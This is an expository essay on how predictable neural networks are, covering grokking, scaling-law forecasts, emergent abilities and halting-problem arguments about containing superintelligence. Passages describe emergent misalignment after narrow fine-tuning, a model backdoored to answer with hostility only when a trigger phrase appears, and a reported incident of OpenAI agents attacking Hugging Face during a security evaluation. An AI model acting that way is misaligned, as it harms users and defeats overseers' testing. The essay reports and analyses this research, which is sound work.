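One frequency does not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, the angle for 25 is only about three degrees from the angle for 17, so 25 scores 0.998 and 17 scores 1. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five scores are added with equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to adding on several clocks at once, each turning at its own rate.

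Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

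These tests are unusually strong because they involved changing the network and checking the effect. They also show that a rule's length is a poor guide to how predictable its results are. Anyone who can add can predict the trained network's answer to nearly any pair of numbers, even though it has over 220,000 weights, but nobody has a shortcut for the centre column of the much shorter Rule 30.

### Gradual change before the jump

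Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure when the rotation method had formed during training. They calculated a restricted loss, keeping only those frequencies in the output, which falls as the method improves. They also calculated an excluded loss on the training pairs, with those frequencies removed, which rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory.

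| Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network first memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000 epochs, it developed the rotation method while the usual measurements hardly changed. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped when it discarded what it had memorised, which had been interfering with its answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, since the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

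Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions. But the million-step division run grokked without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only possible cause. With enough training data the delay disappeared, and the losses on training and unseen pairs fell together.

The two measures have a weakness as forecasting tools, because calculating them requires the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

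### Whether similar networks learn the same method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network could lead it to learn a different method. They called the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network places the two numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them.

A clock face shows why this works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The pair 7 and 9 also adds up to 4, and its halfway point lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The halfway points of all pairs with this sum therefore fall on the same line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their halfway point is the centre, where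 all the lines meet. Using several circles makes up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

The Clock method multiplies its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied the strength of attention in networks that added modulo 59. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider. By their strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had arranged the numbers in clean circles. A forecaster in 2023 could have used a network's design to guess which of the two methods it would learn, but many networks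 would have fitted neither.

More recent work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are two separate methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at what each group represented just after the attention stage. In both networks the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as the Pizza method requires, and they concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that networks that look different in detail share one general method.

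In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the procedure that updates the weights. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the same calculation with angles, and their checks ruled out the Pizza. This need not contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found a doughnut's surface instead of a disc in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, as Sager's do.

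So whether two networks use "the same method" depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Researchers can now be fairly confident that a network of this kind will use angles and a set of frequencies, but the finer details vary. Some of these details are also predictable. Sager and colleagues found that the update procedure largely determines how many neurons take part, and that the number varies little between random starts. Their standard procedure spread the work over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, and a version that gave every neuron an equally strong training signal spread it over the equivalent of 254.

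The frequencies can also be traced to the starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of waves with 11 frequencies. All the waves grow during training, but one with a large initial size and well-matched input and output weights grows exponentially faster and comes to dominate. The paper proves this for a simplified network with very small starting weights. In that setting, a forecaster can tell before training begins which frequency a neuron will probably learn. The starting weights are stored in a computer, so the measurement errors that ruin forecasts of the logistic map do not arise.

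### Forecasting the jump

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, looked for a formula that gives the time of the jump from the settings of the training run. The study covered 384 combinations of settings for simple networks that did addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. The best fit for these was

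$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the network answers 95% of unseen examples correctly, $H$ is the network's width, $D$ is the share of the table used for training, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes the jump come about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it come only 1.2 times sooner.

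The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of $T$. Because the waiting times differed by a factor of about a thousand, a forecast for a single run may well be wrong by a factor of two. Very little of this error comes from chance. When Kataria repeated runs with new random starts, the times typically varied by about 8%, so running a set-up once predicts its waiting time in later runs much better than the formula does.

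*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* takes a more theoretical approach. This 2026 work derives the delay from the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights from the size that memorisation requires to the smaller size that the general method requires:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{C}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

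The two values of $\|\theta\|^2$ are the sums of the squared weights after memorisation and after the jump, and $C$ is a constant that the law does not specify. The law's predictions agreed well with 293 training runs. However, a forecaster does not know the size of the weights after the jump until a similar network has generalised.

The two formulas also differ on the effect of weight decay. Doubling it should halve the delay according to the delay law, but it shortens the wait by only 36% in Kataria's fit. Part of the difference may be because Kataria's formula includes the time spent memorising.

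*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) gives better evidence about cause because it held the size of the weights fixed during training. The networks generalised at every size tested, but the wait grew exponentially with the size over most of the range. This counts against Kataria's conjecture that the jump happens when the weights shrink past a critical fraction of their earlier size.

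*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that the delay also occurs in a simpler model, ridge regression, which is a standard method of fitting a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. The paper derives limits on the delay's length and shows that suitable settings can lengthen or remove it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives another solvable model, in which the theory predicts whether the delay will occur and how long it will last.

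Watching the training run gives a forecaster more information, but training and test accuracy are not enough. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. The paper instead measures how the loss changes as the weights move in different directions, and finds a warning signal before test accuracy jumps. A run that takes twice as long as another to generalise gives about 2.4 times as much warning.

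*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a method for predicting, during training, when the jump will happen. Its predictions were within 20% of the right time in all ten test runs, and the first accurate one came at least 8,800 steps before the jump. The method depends on a threshold that differs between tasks, about 0.61 for modular arithmetic and 0.66 for rearrangements of five objects. Anyone with a new task would therefore need to see some networks generalise before relying on it.

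The late jump surprised researchers in 2022, and they explained it by analysing the inner workings of a network that had already made it. For small networks on modular arithmetic, they can now predict what sort of method a network will probably learn and roughly when. These forecasts rely on hundreds of earlier runs and on knowledge of the task, so researchers could not have made them from the one-line update rule alone. It is also unclear how far the forecasts apply elsewhere. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

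## Large language models

A large language model is also a neural network that learns by gradient descent, but it has billions of weights and learns from trillions of words of text instead of a table of sums. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces whole essays or computer code.

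Forecasters have tried to predict these models' average error, their scores on particular tests, how they behave after a little extra training, and how fast the field advances. The average error has been by far the easiest to predict.

### Average error

A language model's loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the test text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 100% it is zero. Laboratories try to forecast the average loss over a large sample of text.

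They do this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the loss to a model's size, training data or computation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a simple one:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used in the training run and $b$ is a negative number, so the first part shrinks as $C$ grows. The constant $c$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited computation, because no one can be certain of every next word.

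Suppose that $a = 2$, $b = -0.1$ and $c = 1.7$, and that $C$ is 1 for the smallest run:

| Computation | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.700 |
| 10 | 3.289 |
| 100 | 2.962 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.202 |

A laboratory that has completed only the first three runs can forecast the fourth. The loss fell by 0.411 and then by 0.327, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about four fifths as much as the previous one. If this pattern continues, four more tenfold increases would bring the loss to about 2.20.

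The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third run had been 2.972, which is 0.01 higher, the same method would give 2.28 for the fourth. The estimated floor would move further, from 1.7 to about 1.9.

OpenAI used its formula to forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It measured the loss on a collection of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because OpenAI did not publish the three constants or the amount of computation.

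Some forecasts are now more open. The Marin project trains a family of models called Delphi and publishes the details. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the project registered a forecast for its largest run in advance. The run used $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The forecast used 300 times less computation and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Such percentages make forecasts look slightly better than they are, because the floor makes up much of the loss. In the invented example, 0.2% of 2.202 is nearly 1% of the part that training can still reduce.

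Forecasts also depend on the choice of formula. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested forecasts of how well Pythia, a family of open models, predicts the last word of a passage. A formula without a floor on the loss gave a forecast that was 0.5 too low for the model with 12 billion weights. Adding the floor reduced the average error from 22% to 6% for one version of the models and from 22% to 10% for another.

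Many researchers treat the size of the model, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$, separately:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the floor, and the other two terms are what too small a model and too little text add to it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact, and compares it with this one on 112 high-compute training runs, after fitting each formula only to runs that used less compute. The new formula's average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the older one's.

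These successes depend on careful engineering. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights. At each size, they tried different combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. When they tried four combinations, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and it became accurate only with 256. A scaling law therefore describes well-tuned runs. OpenAI says it deliberately built training methods that behave predictably at different sizes, as Wolfram would expect of engineers.

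Even well-tuned small runs support reliable forecasts only over a limited range. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of 128 runs each, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther away, mainly because their estimates of the floor differed widely. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent also widens the range of the forecast as the logarithm of the distance from the small runs grows. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show that standard confidence intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when forecasts extend beyond the data.

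Akman's inference fails badly when the target is average error. GPT-4 is vastly more complicated than the tiny network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which adds modulo 113. Yet OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average error before training had finished, while Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when their network would generalise. But this error is averaged over all kinds of text, so predicting whether a model can write a working program requires a different forecast.

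### Reading the start of a training run

Once a training run has begun, a forecaster can also use its early results. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real runs and showed 11 language models and several statistical methods the first 20% of each, together with the settings, a description and some of the code. A forecast scored 0 if it was no better than repeating the last value seen, and 1 if it was perfect.

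On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62, so each had only a little over a third of the error that comes from repeating the last value. The program had no information about the experiment beyond the curve itself, so most of what was needed to predict the curve was already in its shape.

Reinforcement learning was harder to forecast. In this training, a model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The best language model scored 0.43 on these noisy reward curves, against 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison. About a third of the strongest model's advantage came from reading the description and code. No forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail, and those are the runs a laboratory would most like to stop.

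Showing the language models related runs reduced their error on loss curves by 39%, while giving them software tools and a literature search added little. Zhao and colleagues also tested pairs of runs that differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, two of the language models correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right in only 46% of cases.

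For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) replaces the usual power law with an S-shaped curve, in which success rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Its fits mostly leave out the first 1,500 hours of processor time because the early results made them unstable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared such a curve with one that never levels off. Both fitted the data well, but neither consistently gave the better forecast of later results across training runs and tests, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence about where improvement will stop.

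### Sudden abilities

In 2022 many researchers thought this kind of forecasting could not predict particular abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper gave dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and those with 13 billion or more did much better. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion.

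In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. Wei and colleagues point out that more computation was enough. Google's PaLM, which shared GPT-3's basic design, beat guessing with 540 billion weights. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion, so the results do not show how abruptly the ability appeared between those sizes.

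Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way researchers score the answers can create the jump. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their argument, scores that count an answer as simply right or wrong rise sharply, while the probabilities underneath improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with the same probability, and one mistake spoils the answer:

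| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The right-hand column alone would suggest that the model had learned almost nothing until the left-hand figure passed 70%, but a forecaster who tracked its performance on single tokens could anticipate the ability.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In six of their tasks, the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because some of the jumps came on multiple-choice tests, where a single slip cannot spoil a long answer. They also could not use the smooth loss to predict the model size at which the score would jump.

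*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the smooth measures can improve without any gain in ability. For example, on a test with four options per question, each right equally often, one model might always put 100% probability on the first option, while another always puts 25% on each. The first model's Brier score would be 1.5 and the second's 0.75, where lower is better. Yet neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and both would be right a quarter of the time.

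The same work, by Du and colleagues, defines emergence by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that a tipping point in the loss remains even with continuous measures. If they are right, researchers could use a scaling law, which predicts loss well, to forecast when a model will pass the threshold. But they would first need to know the threshold, and the obvious way to find it is to test models that have already passed it.

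A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and the others 25%, 25% and 20% answers correctly. If further training raises the right option to 35% but one wrong option to 40%, the model answers wrongly, although it has become more confident in the right answer.

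Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that a model's score can jump without a sudden change in its underlying ability. But this does not make scores easy to forecast, and people who use a model usually care whether the whole answer is correct, since code that is 95% correct may not run.

### How often single tasks follow a trend

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from the success rates of smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI explains that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so its method does not work for problems that small models never solve.

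The GPT-4 Technical Report also gives an example of a trend that reversed. A public competition had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. On one of them, Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger. Extending that trend would have meant predicting a poor result for GPT-4, but it did very well.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common such irregularities are. They checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved along a simple curve as the loss fell. It did on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy, or jumped.

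The experimental setup also affected the results. Ten tasks had results from two independent projects that could be compared. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one project but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Scores on a reading test showed no trend in one project, because its models' losses were too similar, but showed a trend in the other, where the losses varied more. Changing the sample of text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

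The 39% figure comes from one set of models and one family of curves, so it is not a fixed share of abilities that people can predict. Performance on a task may jump and still follow an S-shaped curve that a better method could fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their result describes current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulty.

Part of the problem is predicting ability from loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a finding that models with equal loss have equal ability if they are trained on the same text. The two findings are compatible if the differences in task performance come from differences in training text. If so, a law fitted to one collection of text may fail when a laboratory changes the collection,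 as laboratories often do.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss makes task scores hard to forecast, because a single figure hides which tokens the model has learned to predict. It uses a second neural network to predict the scores from the losses on individual tokens, rather than seeking one simple formula for every task.

Small models that score zero had seemed to offer nothing to extrapolate. A method from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gets round this by making the test easier. The researchers show each model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with many words blanked out, and measure how its score rises as they reveal more. In simplified form, their formula is

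$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where $H$ is the share of the solution that the model sees. More computation and more help raise the score in the same way, so they can stand in for each other. If $\beta_1$ were 2 and $\beta_2$ were 10, for instance, revealing another fifth of the solution would do as much good as ten times the computation. The researchers fit the formula to small models with hints, then set $H$ to zero to forecast a large model without them.

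One test of the method used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until they had used $10^{22}$ operations in training. When shown half the words of the solution, models trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The largest model, trained with $10^{23}$ operations, solved 25.9% of the problems. A version of the method that used only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations forecast this score to within 3 percentage points. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it used models a hundred times larger.

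Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is strong evidence that at least some apparently sudden abilities are predictable with the right tool. However, the 3-point forecast needed a stronger model, which was given the solutions and helped the small models choose each word. All versions of the method need solved problems, so they would be harder to apply to an ability that nobody has yet demonstrated or written down. Forecasters also cannot build a test for an ability they have not thought of.

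### Unexpected effects of narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, in which a small amount of extra training changed a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

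The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that called for AI to enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. Most of the model's answers were still normal, and the rate of harmful ones was lower on a broader set of questions. The effect was also weaker in other models.

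Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user's request explained that the code was for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before the original result was published showed it to be highly unexpected. Like the surprise over Rule 30, this is evidence about what people can predict by intuition alone. The experiment was cheap, and anyone who trained the model and asked it a few dozen general questions would probably have found the effect.

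Once researchers knew about the effect, they could produce it deliberately. Turner and her colleagues did so by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights.

Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that were linked to morally dubious characters in its training text. Narrow training on bad answers strengthened these patterns. Boosting one of them produced harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model. On this account, training a model to write flawed code also affects its other behaviour, because its earlier training tied writing such code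 to a type of character.

If the effect depends on what a model has learned before, the original model should contain clues to it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for them in the activity that each test question produces in a model before the narrow training, and could use it to predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but showed less of the broad effect, and found no strong case.

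These are real forecasts of an effect that experts had failed to expect a year earlier. However, they only cover which questions a model will answer badly after a kind of training that researchers already know is risky. Nobody has shown that the same method would reveal the next unexpected effect.

### Progress across the field

Forecasts of AI progress in general show the same mixture of steady totals and surprising parts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests, on subjects such as software repair, mathematics and computer use, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

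Using data up to December 2025, Epoch had estimated that the index was growing by about 15 points a year. Extending that line from GPT-5's score gives 166 for September 2026, one point below the true value. Epoch also found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the earlier rate was roughly 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score would have given only about 153 for September 2026.

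Scores on a single test can change much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. Astra's score depends on the software that connects it to the puzzles. With software that used features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9% on the same day.

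The index is smoother than individual test scores partly because it averages over many tests. Someone with an accurate forecast of the index may still be unable to predict which tasks the next model will manage.

Expert judgement has been less accurate than the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts for predictions, and in 2026 it reported that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Exponential growth bias would produce such underestimates, but experts might also be cautious for other reasons, such as doubts about whether the tests measure anything useful. It is too early to check their longer-term forecasts. In a spring 2026 survey that used a demanding definition of AGI, the median expert predicted it would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

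### Prediction by running a copy

Forecasters can predict what a trained language model will do without relying on trends, by running a copy of it. Anyone who has the model's weights can copy them, give the copy the same input and see what it does. AI Impacts doubted that a copy of a brain could stay accurate for even a second, but a copy of a language model has exactly the same weights as the original. This method simulates every step, which always works for a cellular automaton with a known starting state. It can't be used before the model has been trained, and several other things limit it in practice.

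Chance is one reason a large language model's output is hard to predict. The program that picks each token usually draws it at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. A forecaster can estimate how often each kind of answer occurs, but estimating rare ones takes many runs. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it. At a million answers a day, users would encounter it about 100 times daily. A tester would need about 30,000 answers without a single case to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

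Developers can remove this randomness by making the program always pick the most probable token. The answers may still differ, because computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the order of the steps can affect the rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. The number of other users' requests a processor is handling at the same time can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the program picks, and everything after it may then change too.

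Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in 2025. They sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to the same model, set to pick the most probable token every time, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged over Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Engineers can therefore remove this obstacle to prediction, unlike the measurement error in a chaotic system.

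Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model could receive. The Delphi models work with 128,256 different tokens, so there are more than $10^{51}$ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Testers have to assume that the inputs they try are a fair guide to the rest. Betley and colleagues showed how that assumption can fail. They trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers to general questions when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who had a perfect copy of this model but didn't know the phrase would have predicted good behaviour.

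Running a copy becomes harder still when the model acts as an agent, using software, reading websites and carrying out long tasks. Its later inputs then depend on the effects of its earlier actions, so the forecaster also has to copy the relevant part of the world. A small difference between the test environment and the real one may lead the agent to take different actions.

Behaviour that is rare in one agent is likely to appear at least once among many. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule during a task, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Agents that can read one another's messages are not independent, so one agent's idea may spread to the others, and tests of a single copy cannot show how far it will spread. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a large group of its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face days earlier, during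 a security evaluation. To predict what such a group will do, a forecaster would have to run the whole group together many times, in a place where it can do no harm.

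## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be predicted

Some writers hold that mathematics proves no amount of testing could make an advanced AI predictable. Most of their proofs rely on a theorem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s, which is also used to show that some questions about Rule 110 and the Game of Life are undecidable.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen, given the text of a program and its input. To see why no program can do this correctly in every case, suppose that somebody has written one and called it Predict. A programmer can then use Predict as a part of another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input and follows three instructions:

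1. Use Predict to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If the result is "stops", go round in a loop for ever.
3. If the result is "runs for ever", stop.

The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Predict's result is "stops", Contrary loops for ever, and if the result is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Both results are wrong, and if Predict never produces a result, it has failed too. The argument doesn't depend on how Predict works, so any program written to do the same job must fail on at least one case.

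Suppose Predict runs a program for a million steps and returns "runs for ever" if it has not stopped by then. When Contrary is given its own text, it spends more than a million steps running Predict, receives the result "runs for ever", and stops. Anyone who reads the two programs can work out what Contrary will do, and a predictor with a high enough step limit would get it right. But a programmer could build another contrary program around that predictor.

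In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can determine correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. For example, no single method can determine for all programs whether they will ever output the number 7. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 1,000 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

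### From stopping to doing harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine a checker that takes a program and a description of the state of the world, and determines whether running the program would harm people. Suppose we want to know whether any given program $T$ stops. We write a new program that runs $T$ and then does something that harms people. $T$ can't hurt anyone while it is running inside the computer, so the new program does harm exactly when $T$ stops. A checker that was right about every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

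To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent program can simulate a universal computer. It could then run any program, including the harmful one just described. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every superintelligence, where containing one means stopping it from acting when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every program, and some programs can still be predicted. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published the following month by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Kuhn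 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a competition on AI risk, make a similar comparison with calculators. No program can determine for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, but manufacturers still make reliable calculators.

Much of the conclusion also comes from the definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow every harmless program. A more cautious controller could approve only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. It would block many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out such a controller. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a small error rate must remain even in the best case, but they do not consider that all the errors could be false alarms.

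The usefulness of such a controller would depend on how many valuable programs engineers can prove harmless. Formal verification, the branch of computing that supplies such proofs, works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think it would not work for a superintelligence that observes the state of the world through powerful sensors. This objection is serious because nobody knows how to write a precise specification of "harms people", but it is a judgement about engineering that does not follow from the halting problem.

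Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the argument but think it puts a burden on developers. In their view, developers can strictly prove safety only for systems that cannot run every possible computation, and large language models with external memory can run them all. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that a person with pencil and paper can also run any program but is not unpredictable in principle. A system that can run any program can still have provable properties. For example, no effect in the Game of Life spreads faster than one cell per step, and a computer without a network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs.

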